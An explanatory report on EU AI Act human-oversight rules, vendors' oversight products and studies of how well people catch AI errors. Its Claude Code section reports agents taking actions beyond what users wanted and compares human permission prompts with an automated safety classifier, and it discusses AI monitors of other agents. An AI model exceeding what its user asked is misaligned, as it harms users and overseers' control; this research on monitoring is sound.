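# Human oversight of AI as a product: how safety rules become sales claims, and whether the oversight works

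## What does the law ask of human oversight, and how does that become a product?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people monitor an AI system who can understand, disregard, reverse or stop what it does. Engineers developed the idea before today's AI, for aircraft and remotely operated machines, where a person watched the automation and could take the controls. Lawmakers now apply it to software that marks exams, sorts job applications or helps decide who gets a loan. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as "high-risk", and companies have begun to sell that oversight as review software, hired reviewers, audits and certificates. It is unclear whether these purchases lead anyone to catch an AI system's mistakes, and they may only produce evidence that a person was there.

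### A lender and its suppliers

A hypothetical consumer lender buys an AI system that reads each loan application and recommends approval or refusal. Because the lender expects the law to require human oversight, it also buys a "human review" tool. The tool shows a loan officer the application beside the AI's recommendation, has buttons to accept or change the recommendation, and records who clicked what and when.

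The Act has names for most of the parties here, and their definitions appear in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the text by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The company that develops the loan-screening system and markets it under its own name is the provider. The lender is the deployer, because it uses the system under its own authority. An outside auditor that tests, inspects or certifies systems against the Act is a conformity assessment body, and the regulator is the national market surveillance authority. "Oversight vendor", meaning the seller of the review tool, is not a term from the Act. The Act's list of "operators" covers providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors, and a firm that sells only a review screen is none of these. A provider that sells the AI and the tool for checking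 it as a package is also an oversight vendor.

The lender's system is almost certainly high-risk. The European Commission gives credit scoring that can deny someone a loan as an example of a high-risk use. Its draft guidelines, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports, split this into two uses, and either is enough to make a system high-risk. Assessing creditworthiness means judging a person's ability and willingness to pay, and establishing a credit score means putting a number on that judgement.

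The lender's system is still high-risk after the lender adds the review tool. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends on a system's purpose, which a human reviewer does not change. A provider can claim an exemption if, for example, the AI does only narrow procedural or preparatory work. Adding a human to the process is not enough to qualify, and a system that profiles people cannot be exempt. The guidelines are a non-binding draft, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

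Sales material matters legally because the Act defines a system's purpose partly by what the provider writes in its promotional material. On the European Commission's reading, a provider whose brochure promotes loan screening cannot avoid the high-risk rules by excluding that use in its terms of service. A lender can also take on the provider's duties, for instance by turning a general-purpose chatbot into a loan screener. If the review tool also contains AI, such as a model that summarises each application for the officer, the draft's rule on combined systems suggests that regulators would treat the tool and the screening system as one, provided that their joint output materially influences the decision.

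### What Articles 14 and 26 require

The main duty is in Article 14 of the EU AI Act. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a high-risk system must be designed, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee it "effectively" while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, autonomy and context.

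The provider can build the oversight measures into the system, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For the lender, a built-in measure might be a screen that displays the main reasons for a refusal. A measure left to the lender might be a rule that a second officer looks at every refusal above a certain sum. Either way, the people who do the overseeing must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

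- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a given case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something similar.

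These are all abilities, the first three concerning what the loan officer knows and the last two what the officer can do. None concerns what the officer actually does, so an officer could have all five and still accept every recommendation. The wording on automation bias is especially modest, since people can be aware of a tendency and still give in to it. The only number in the article is in a special rule for remote biometric identification, which requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The article sets no minimum catch rate (the share of an AI system's errors that reviewers detect and correct) for loans or anything else.

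Article 26, as published on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires the lender, as a deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The lender must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, tell applicants that it uses the system, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. A bank or other financial institution that complies with the internal governance rules of financial services law is treated as having met the monitoring duty, but this exception does not cover the duty to assign competent people.

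Of these requirements, authority is probably the hardest for a vendor to supply. A tool can display an override button, but only the lender can ensure that officers who use it often are not penalised for missing the day's quota. Yet an article from IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, describes teams that point to an organisational chart and assume this satisfies the duty.

None of this binds the lender yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts and toys. Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025),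 a timeline last updated in October 2026. By then the standards bodies had published one of the harmonised standards, on quality management, and were still working on the rest, so a lender that buys an oversight tool in late 2026 is buying it to meet a duty that has no official technical specification.

### From duty to purchase

The lender can buy a feature such as the override button, a record such as a log or certificate, or a reviewer's working hours. None of these guarantees "effective" oversight, which depends on what the loan officer does in practice.

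A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), translates each paragraph of Article 14 into practical measures, such as an interface for monitoring, a governance structure with staff training, and a choice of how much autonomy to give the system. For automation bias, it proposes a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether people notice. In one example, the system recommends an unsuitable insulin dose, and the doctor has to spot the mistake, mark it and enter the right dose.

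This is a seeded-error test, the only measure in the guide that could yield a catch rate. AESIA limits it to test environments, reasoning that planted errors in live use could cause real ones. That concern is fair for insulin, but the limit means the results come from people in a test or training session, who may well be more alert than they are during ordinary work.

The guide ends with a list of 32 kinds of document that providers and deployers can produce to help show compliance. By a rough count, 19 are manuals, including one that describes the forced-error function, and most of the others set out requirements or governance arrangements. AESIA advises deployers to analyse how people respond to the planted errors, but the list does not include a record of how many errors they caught. The provider and the lender could produce all 32 documents without knowing whether the loan officers notice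 mistakes.

For high-risk uses, AESIA usually recommends a human in the loop, which strictly means that a person must approve or make each decision. It recommends this even where there are many decisions, though it concedes that such review is often impossible at high volume. The obvious response for a lender with thousands of applications and a few officers is to buy a tool that makes each review very fast.

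Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that Article 14 sets a standard of capability, but outsiders can observe only procedure, such as whether the company assigned someone and whether training took place. Bauer calls procedure a poor proxy and adds that a regulator can verify capability no better than a client can. That last claim seems too strong, because anyone with enough access to the loan officers could run a seeded-error test on them, and a regulator might get that access where a client would not. The paper is a theoretical model of liability law, and Bauer runs a compliance advisory firm, but the gap between capability and procedure is visible in the legal articles themselves and does not depend on the model.

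In this report, oversight is substantive if it measurably prevents or corrects errors and harm. It is performative if it produces records of human involvement but changes few or no outcomes.

The records reveal little about whether a reviewer corrects the AI's errors. Suppose, hypothetically, that the lender receives 1,000 applications a month and the AI gets 50 of them wrong. A careful officer changes 40 recommendations, all of them wrong, which leaves 10 wrong decisions. A hurried officer also changes 40, but only 2 of them were wrong. The other 38 changes introduce new errors, so the lender ends up with 48 + 38 = 86 wrong decisions, compared with 50 if it had used the AI alone. The override rate, the share of all outputs that reviewers change, is 4% for both officers. The catch rate, the share of the AI's errors that reviewers correct, is 80% for the careful officer and 4% for the hurried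 one. An officer who accepts all 1,000 recommendations leaves an equally complete log, but that oversight is purely performative.

AESIA wants systems to record both what the AI proposed and what the person finally did. These records are enough to calculate an override rate, but a catch rate also requires knowing which proposals were wrong. That is unusually hard in lending, because a lender does not normally find out whether someone it refused would have repaid.

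### Humanwashing

A record of human oversight doesn't show whether the oversight worked, which leaves room for a sales technique that *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) names by analogy with greenwashing. Humanwashing means using language about human involvement to present a system in the best possible light, without disclosing its possible downsides. The paper mainly criticizes the phrase "human in the loop", which people often use loosely for any human involvement.

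They argue that the phrase mixes up two kinds of loop. In an information loop, a person hears what is going on, as when a colleague promises to keep someone "in the loop". Nobody normally expects that person to act. In a control loop, a term from engineering, sensors send readings to a controller, the controller sends instructions to the machinery, and the effects show up in the next readings. Early writing on remotely operated machines extended this circuit to include a human supervisor, who was literally in the loop and expected to act by default.

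Deployed decision systems have no such circuit, according to Wilson and colleagues. Information arrives from many places, a decision goes out, and nothing routinely flows back to the sources. The lender fits this description quite well. Data come in from the application form and perhaps a credit bureau, a refusal goes out to the applicant, and the loan officer gets no feedback if the refusal was a mistake. A vendor that advertises a "human in the loop" may therefore be offering the reassurance of a control loop when its product only supplies information.

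The argument can wrongly exclude cases of real human control. A loan officer who must approve each decision, and who has the time and authority to refuse, has real control over the outcome whether or not the process is literally a loop. Article 14 requires both information and control, and it doesn't depend on the loop metaphor. The distinction is useful for identifying products that provide only information, such as a dashboard that an officer can watch but has no practical power to act on.

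Wilson and colleagues offer a short test for claims about humans in the loop. Someone applying it first asks whether the person helps train the system or takes part in its decisions. If the person takes part in decisions, the next questions are what effect they have, or are supposed to have, and whether any work provides evidence of that effect. If the human has no evident effect, the claim is likely to be humanwashing. This puts a heavy burden of proof on the seller, since a reviewer who catches plenty of errors that nobody counts would fail along with one who catches none. That is perhaps the right default for a buyer, although failing the test shows only that a claim lacks support, not that the oversight fails.

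The paper is a conceptual argument and does not measure how common humanwashing is or how often people in these roles change a decision. It proposes studying both by surveying people who work with AI systems, including on how often they override the systems, and by closely observing their daily work. The paper also points to a wider vagueness outside the EU. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office insists that human input to decisions must be "meaningful", but academic papers, suppliers' promotion and deployed systems rarely make clear how to achieve this.

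## What do vendors sell as human oversight, and what do they claim for it?

The lender's review tool belongs to one of about seven kinds of product that companies sell as human oversight. Article 14 lists five abilities that an overseer must have, and the table is a rough reading of which ones each product can provide. "Partly" means the product helps but the overseer also needs something else.

| Product | Understand and monitor the system | Stay aware of automation bias | Interpret the output | Disregard or override it | Intervene or stop |
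|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval queues, review prompts and stop buttons | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Logs and evidence files | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Governance platforms | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| Outsourced reviewers | With training | With training | With training | If the deployer allows it | If the deployer allows it |
| Training | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No |
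| Audits and certificates | No | No | No | No | No |
| AI monitors | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly |

Many vendors bundle several of these. The ones named below are examples, not a representative sample.

### Approval queues and stop buttons

An approval queue pauses an AI system before it acts and asks a person for permission. Many of these queues are for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps by calling other software, such as an email or payment service. SupraWall's *Human-in-the-Loop AI Agents* describes a typical design. The customer writes a policy listing the actions that need approval, such as any card charge. When the agent attempts one, SupraWall's software suspends it and sends a reviewer the details through a dashboard, email or the messaging app Slack. If nobody answers within a set time, usually 15 minutes to an hour, the software denies the request. A separate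 control suspends the agent altogether.

The powers to override and stop an AI system are real, and software can supply them almost completely. How well people use them depends partly on how the software is set up. The analytics company SAS (2025) describes a "parallel" stop, in which a request waits for approval while other processes continue, so the reviewer can go to lunch and approve it afterwards. SAS concedes that critical work could then miss the oversight it needs. Velatir, which sells approval tools, warns that too many false alarms train reviewers to click "approve" without thinking.

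A lender also has to decide what happens when no reviewer responds. *EU AI Act Compliance* (Rogers, 2026), a guide from the AI software company OpenRouter, uses a credit decision as an example and recommends denial by default for high-risk systems. That is cautious if it means that no decision goes out until someone has looked at it. But if the software records the timeout as a refused loan, the applicant is turned down because no officer responded in time.

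In a second guide, SupraWall claims that its approval policies, agent controls and evidence export "directly satisfy all four Article 14 requirements". Article 14 lists five abilities, while SupraWall lists interruption, monitoring, override and documentation. SupraWall's list omits automation bias and correct interpretation of the output, and Article 14 does not mention documentation. SupraWall also treats the word "meaningful" in Article 14 as legally significant, but the word does not appear in the European Commission's text of the article. For the claim to be true, the customer's reviewers would have to understand the agent, read its requests correctly and know their own tendency to approve them, but SupraWall offers no evidence about any reviewer.

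### Logs and evidence files

The same software usually produces the record. SupraWall's sample evidence file contains one request to send an external email, which the agent made at 09:12:44 and an operator approved at 09:14:01. It has fields for the tool, the reviewer, the decision and the times, but none for whether the decision was right. The file also includes a successful test of the stop button, which took effect in 47 milliseconds, but no test of the person who is supposed to press it.

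ArkForge's *The HITL Compliance Trap* (2026), where HITL means "human in the loop", criticizes ordinary logs on similar grounds. In its example, a log shows that reviewer 4421 approved loan application 9874 at 14:32:07. The log doesn't show what the reviewer saw, whether the review took three seconds or three minutes, or whether "reviewer 4421" was a person. To fix this, ArkForge sells a signed record that contains the reviewer's identity, the length of the review and a cryptographic fingerprint of everything the AI processed. ArkForge stores the record where the lender cannot alter it.

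This would make it harder to change the records later, but it's weaker evidence than it looks. In ArkForge's sample code, the lender's own application supplies the fingerprint, the times and the duration. So the signature seems to show only that nobody changed those values later, not that they were accurate to begin with. Even an accurate duration shows only how long a review was open. The officer might have been on the phone, or read everything carefully and still missed the mistake.

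WalkMe, whose software adds guidance on top of other applications, combines the record with a prompt. On the lender's screen, the software could explain the AI's limits beside each recommendation, require the officer to acknowledge them and offer a one-click override. WalkMe's *AI Human Oversight* (2026) says of such prompts: "This reduces automation bias." It gives no data comparing how often people accept wrong recommendations with and without the prompt, which WalkMe would need to support the claim. Throughout, it cites WalkMe's own "messaging source document" as its authority.

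WalkMe also advises customers to measure whether oversight works by recording which outputs people accepted, flagged or overrode. These records give an override rate, which was 4% for both the careful and the hurried loan officer in the earlier example. WalkMe updated the page on 29 July 2026, two days after the postponement of the high-risk rules took effect, but the page still gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the duties become enforceable.

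### Governance platforms

A governance platform keeps an inventory of the AI systems an organisation uses, along with risk ratings, policies and evidence for auditors. *PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) compares ten prominent platforms by the features their vendors explicitly support. All ten keep a registry of AI systems, and nine assess risks. Eight automatically test AI models, for example for fairness or accuracy. Seven assess compliance with particular regulations or standards, four through questionnaires and three by automatically scanning code or monitoring systems. VerifyWise charges $799 a month and Collibra $170,000 a year, while three of the ten publish no price.

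None of these common components tests the human reviewers. A platform can help the lender's officers understand the system if someone has recorded the system's limits in the registry. Some platforms can also block actions that break a policy.

Yang and colleagues compared features and prices, not results, and they have a rival tool to promote. It uses a language model to compare a written description of an AI system with five policies, which takes under two minutes and costs about $3. Its ratings of violations agreed fairly well with human experts' ratings (a rank correlation of 0.63, where 1 would be perfect agreement). But it, too, checks documents, so a lender that overstated its oversight would presumably get too favorable a rating.

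Credo AI, one of the ten vendors, promises, "We deliver compliance out of the box." It offers ready-made policy packs for the EU AI Act and other frameworks, automatic generation of evidence and "audit-ready documentation". These could well save a compliance team months of work, and Credo AI's claim to make compliance ten times faster may be true of the paperwork. But software alone can't make the lender compliant, because Article 26 requires the lender to assign oversight to competent, trained people and give them authority.

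The research firm Gartner expects spending on AI governance to reach $492 million in 2026 and to pass $1 billion by 2030 (*Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms*, 2026). Gartner benefits from interest in this market because it sells advice to executives who might buy AI governance platforms and to technology companies that might sell them.

The estimate is also uncertain. In August 2026, Gartner (2026) put spending on AI governance platforms at $275 million for 2026, rising by 68% to $462 million in 2027. The February forecast implies growth of about 19% a year to reach $1 billion by 2030. Gartner may have defined the market differently, since the August figures treat platforms as part of spending on AI security. Neither forecast gives a separate figure for human oversight, and neither appears to include reviewers' wages.

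Gartner's case for the platforms rests partly on a survey of 360 organisations in the second quarter of 2025. Organisations that had deployed a platform were 3.4 times more likely to achieve "high effectiveness" in AI governance than those that had not. Gartner doesn't define high effectiveness in its announcement or give the percentages behind the ratio. A ratio of 3.4 could mean that 17% of platform users and 5% of the others achieved high effectiveness, or that 68% and 20% did.

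The result is also only a correlation. A bank with a large compliance department is more likely to buy a platform, and probably governs its AI better with or without one. If the organisations rated themselves, those that had recently paid for a platform may have scored themselves too highly. The survey is therefore weak evidence that platforms improve governance in general. It is no evidence that they improve human oversight, because the published result doesn't cover errors that reviewers caught.

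An older review raised doubts about whether anyone checks governance tools. In *Risky Analysis*, a report for the World Privacy Forum, a nonprofit research group, Kaye and Dixon (2023) examined tools from governments and international bodies. More than 38% of these tools mentioned, recommended or used at least one of three measures that researchers had found problematic for judging AI systems. VentureBeat reports that the review covered 18 tools, so 38% is about seven. It also reports that some of the techniques came from Microsoft, IBM and Google, which build many of the systems being measured.

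The review applied a harsh test by counting mere mentions, and it did not cover commercial platforms. It is relevant today mostly for its warning that a tool nobody has evaluated can create false confidence. Kaye and Dixon still thought such tools were worth improving, because good ones can show whether an AI system works as intended.

### The case for buying logs and inventories

The vendors' best argument is that nobody can oversee a system they don't know about or can't see into. Regly's *EU AI Act Article 14 Explained* (2026), a guide for financial firms, argues that people can't monitor a system without seeing how it performs over time, and can't step in when needed without a clear record of what it has done. If one of the lender's branches has quietly started using a chatbot to rank applicants, nobody at head office will oversee the chatbot until an inventory finds it.

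Logs also preserve information that the lender can't recreate later. If a customer complaint reveals that the AI has been misreading a type of payslip, the lender needs a record of what the AI originally recommended to find the affected applications and check which errors its officers caught. Legal pressure is another reason to keep logs. *Part A*, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's framework for assessing governance platforms, argues that regulators, plaintiffs and business customers all now want evidence of what a system did and who authorised it.

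This argument is sound, so logs and inventories are worth buying even for a lender that cares only about catching errors. But it doesn't show that buying them is enough. Regly itself warns that reviews can become a formality when nobody has defined what the reviewer should do, and that a firm cannot fully outsource its responsibility to a vendor.

### Reviewers, training and certificates

A company can also pay a vendor to supply the overseers. CloudFactory, which supplies outsourced workers for AI projects, markets "external expertise" to businesses facing the AI Act. Article 14 requires oversight by "natural persons" but does not specify who employs them, so a contractor could in principle have all five abilities.

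Authority is again the obstacle when human review is outsourced. The ICO's *Human review*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, tells organisations that outsource review to check that it happens at the right stages. It also asks for reviewers who are qualified, trained and independent, have manageable caseloads, and can influence senior decisions. A staffing firm can hire and train people, and limit their caseload if the client pays for enough of them, but it can't easily give them influence over the lender's senior managers.

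The consultancy ADVISORI, in *Article 14 AI Act*, offers to train oversight staff, including in how to prevent automation bias, and to design stop mechanisms. A course can supply the awareness of automation bias that Article 14 calls for. But WalkMe, which sells prompts that would replace such training, argues that training before deployment doesn't help someone while they review an output.

The best-known certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. The certification body DQS says an accredited auditor assesses the management system in two stages, issues a certificate if it conforms to the standard, and then returns for periodic checks. BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* offers the standard, training in it, an assessment before certification, and certification.

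A certificate means that an auditor found the lender's way of managing AI to conform to the standard. It doesn't certify the loan-screening system or the loan officers' ability to spot a wrong recommendation. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that the standard focuses on an organisation's practices and processes, whereas the AI Act targets the development and use of individual AI systems. A well-run management system might lead the lender to test its officers, but customers can't tell from the certificate alone whether the lender tested them or how they performed.

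### AI monitors

Some vendors now sell AI to monitor other AI, arguing that people are too slow to do it. Gartner (2025) called these products "guardian agents" and predicted that they would make up 10–15% of the market for AI agents by 2030. Its analyst Avivah Litan argued that "humans cannot keep up" with the errors and malicious activity in systems of many fast-moving agents. Deloitte applies the idea to loan operations and repeats Gartner's division of guardian agents into monitors that track actions for follow-up, reviewers that check content, and protectors that adjust or block actions automatically.

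Litan's point about speed is hard to dispute, but Article 14 still requires that people be able to oversee the system. A monitor that alerts a loan officer can help the officer detect anomalies. A protector that blocks a bad decision by itself may prevent harm, but it does so without human oversight.

The alerts also limit how many errors the officer can catch. In the earlier example, the AI gets 50 of 1,000 applications wrong. Suppose a monitor flags 100 applications, including 30 of the 50 errors, and the officer reads only the flagged ones. Even a perfect officer then has a catch rate of 60%, and the other 20 errors go through unseen. This might still be better than a tired officer skimming all 1,000. To find out, the lender would need to know how many errors the monitor misses.

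Buyers can't use Gartner's first guide to the guardian agent market, published in February 2026, to judge product quality, because guides of this type describe representative vendors without rating them (The Hacker News, 2026). Bigeye's *Gartner® Market Guide for Guardian Agents* (2026) prominently announces that Gartner named the company a "Representative Vendor". The claim is true, but being named is not a judgement on the quality of the product.

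On Futurium, a discussion site run by the European Commission, a commenter on *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* proposed automating the evidence of oversight too. AI agents would record people's opportunities to intervene and would assess whether the legal conditions for oversight had been met.

### Checks for oversight "theatre"

The criticism that human oversight can be empty is now itself used to sell consulting. Quintant's *Human Oversight Effectiveness Review* asks potential clients, "Is your human oversight of AI genuine — or theatre?" It offers to find steps where people rubber-stamp decisions, lack context or cannot override the AI, and to give the client an "oversight effectiveness score". The score reflects whether reviewers have enough information, authority and time to intervene.

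These are sensible things to check, since a reviewer with ten seconds per case probably isn't catching much. But the score measures effectiveness only if it goes up when reviewers catch more errors, and Quintant doesn't mention testing whether they catch any. A client could score well because its officers have good information, full authority and plenty of time, even if they agree with the AI out of habit.

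Langer, Lazar and Baum argue in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) that effective human oversight is harder to audit than documentation, cybersecurity or the accuracy of outputs, which auditors can check against defined standards and thresholds.

Some vendors point to more direct measures. Kovrr, which sells software for measuring cyber and AI risk, recommends tracking how long decisions take, how much reviewers differ from one another, how often their overrides are correct and how they perform on deliberately planted errors. A lender that did all this would have a good idea of whether its officers were catching errors. Narrativa (2026), another AI vendor, cites a mammography study in which researchers introduced known errors and measured whether the people reviewing the scans found them. Narrativa presents applying the same principle to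 regulated AI as a proposal, not as current practice.

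## How well do people catch AI errors in practice?

To find out whether its loan officers prevent mistakes, the lender needs three numbers: the AI's error rate, e; the officers' catch rate, h; and f, the share of correct recommendations that the officers wrongly override. If every override flips the outcome, as it does when the only options are approval and refusal, the final error rate is:

e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

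The first part is the AI errors that the officers miss, and the second is the new errors they introduce. Suppose the AI handles 10,000 applications and gets 5% of them wrong, which is 500 errors, and the officers wrongly override 1% of the 9,500 correct decisions. The table compares a team that catches 20% of the AI's errors with one that catches 70%.

| | Catch rate of 20% | Catch rate of 70% |
|---|---|---|
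| AI errors caught | 100 | 350 |
| AI errors missed | 400 | 150 |
| New errors from wrong overrides | 95 | 95 |
| Errors left at the end | 495 | 245 |
| Override rate | 1.95% | 4.45% |

A dashboard would show "100% human reviewed" for both teams, although the weaker team reviewed 10,000 applications and reduced the number of errors by five.

Review helps only if the officers correct more errors than they create, so h must exceed f(1 − e)/e. The threshold is 19% in this example, and it rises steeply as the AI improves. If the AI's error rate falls to 1% and f stays the same, the threshold is 99%. Even the stronger team then increases the number of errors, because it catches 70 of the AI's 100 errors but adds 99 of its own, leaving 129. The lender therefore can't assume that officers who improved on last year's model will still do so after the model is updated.

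The formula counts all errors equally. In lending, a wrong refusal mostly hurts the applicant and a wrong approval mostly hurts the lender, so it would make sense to calculate the two separately.

### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed recent data on human review, and it also sells a replacement for that review. In manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming, asks the user for permission before it runs a command, much like the approval queues that other vendors sell. In "auto mode", an automated classifier reviews the commands instead and blocks those it judges dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, compares the two modes.

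Users approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate alone doesn't show how well they catch dangerous commands, because most commands are probably safe, as Anthropic acknowledges. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all commands. More suggestively, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They evidently do push back on some requests, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with than a single command does.

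Anthropic ran a seeded-error test with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. They caught 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%).

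The classifier let 116 commands through, and the testers caught only six of those. Adding the testers as a second check after the classifier would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. People who saw only a few leftover prompts might do better, since the testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but it might not account for the whole drop, because testers who click quickly may also get through more prompts.

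Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result. The testers also had little reason to protect code that wasn't theirs, so a developer guarding a real database would probably be more careful. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and people who know they are being evaluated tend to make an effort. I expect the catch rate for working developers to be higher than 13.6%, but it would have to be several times higher to match the classifier's.

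The comparison also leaves out f, because Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier stopped safe commands in this experiment. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives both error rates for an earlier version of the classifier, which wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from employees' work and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic wrote that for someone who carefully checks every action, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression". Its August post still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

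Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It used an AI model to judge how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Field evidence on human review is rare, but users had chosen their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

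### Doctors reading scans

Experts reviewing work in their own field can do much better than Anthropic's testers, but their results vary widely. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious mammograms looked on a standard scale. The researchers showed them made-up suggested ratings, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

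*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, breaks down the results by radiologists' experience. When the AI's suggestion was correct, all three groups rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists got 19.8% right, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the very experienced 45.5%, so even the most experienced group missed more than half of the errors. The review cautions against applying these figures directly to clinics, where the AI would be real and presumably wrong less than 30% of the time.

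A crossover study of knee injuries gave a more encouraging result. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals each examined MRI scans of 200 knees for a torn ligament, once with a real AI system's diagnosis and once without it. The rounds were in random order, at least 14 days apart. The clinicians were right 87.2% of the time alone and 96.4% of the time with the AI.

In the researchers' breakdown of the 8,000 assisted readings, the AI was wrong in about 9.1%, and the clinicians still reached the right diagnosis in about 67% of those. When the AI was right, they got the diagnosis wrong about 0.7% of the time. The final error rate was therefore 9.1% × 33% + 90.9% × 0.7%, or about 3.6%. That is far lower than the AI's 9.1% or the clinicians' own 12.8%, so the oversight was substantive, at least in a laboratory.

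Even so, the AI misled some of them. In 132 readings, a clinician who had given the right diagnosis alone gave the wrong one after seeing the AI's mistake. These made up 45.5% of all errors in the assisted round. On scans the AI got wrong, the clinicians were right about 77% of the time without its advice and 67% with it. Many of the misleading cases occurred when the AI's displayed confidence was low, although the researchers had warned the clinicians not to rely on it then. In later interviews with 20 of the clinicians, all denied that the AI had misled them. This is a problem for the Article 14 requirement that overseers stay aware of automation bias, since these clinicians didn't recognise the bias in themselves even after a warning.

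It isn't clear why the knee clinicians caught so many more errors than the radiologists. The knee clinicians saw a confidence level beside each diagnosis, and they hadn't just watched the AI get ten cases in a row right. The tasks also differed in difficulty. The knee result depends on only about 18 scans that the AI got wrong, so a slightly different set of scans could have changed it noticeably.

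### Recruiters and bankers who overrode the AI

Oversight can also fail for reasons other than automation bias. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Of the experiments, theirs is the closest to the lender's situation.

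The researchers first recruited 528 people as applicants. To simulate doing a job, the applicants added up numbers for five minutes. To simulate repaying a loan, they decided how much of a sum of money to return to the lender. The researchers then trained AI models to predict how well each applicant would do. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favored men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" models ignored both.

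Each professional then made 12 choices, each between two applicants. One group had no AI, one had the fair AI and one had the generic AI. The professionals knew which kind they had, and the researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had performed.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic, discriminatory one. Without AI, they had tended to favor women over men. The fair AI removed that tendency, while the generic AI led them to discriminate against women and against Italian applicants. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

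The professionals often overrode the AI's recommendations. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and found that people overrode the fair AI partly to favor the kinds of applicant they preferred. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. Someone reading a log of these decisions would see reviewers actively exercising their judgement, and overriding the AI far more often than Claude Code users do, but would not see that the overrides let some discrimination through and introduced more.

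The experiment also shows that the catch rate depends on what someone decides to count as an error. The generic lending model predicted repayment with 91.7% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for the fair one, so a banker who overrode it to avoid discriminating might have lost money. In follow-up interviews and workshops with thirteen of the professionals, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. A lender shouldn't expect its officers to catch profitable but discriminatory refusals unless it tells them that these are errors.

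The study's tasks, adding up numbers and returning money in a game, are not much like having a career or repaying a mortgage. Professionals might also trust an AI more if it had a record of predicting real defaults. The study is therefore better evidence that overrides can go wrong than of how often they do in banks.

### Does a reviewer improve on the AI alone?

The formula implies that a reviewer can make a good AI worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found that this happened often in experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

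On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but slightly worse (by 0.23 standard deviations) than whichever of the two was better alone. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

For example, in one of the experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, people 55% and the combination 69%. When identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The knee study fits this only partly, because the AI was somewhat more accurate than the clinicians, yet the combination still beat both.

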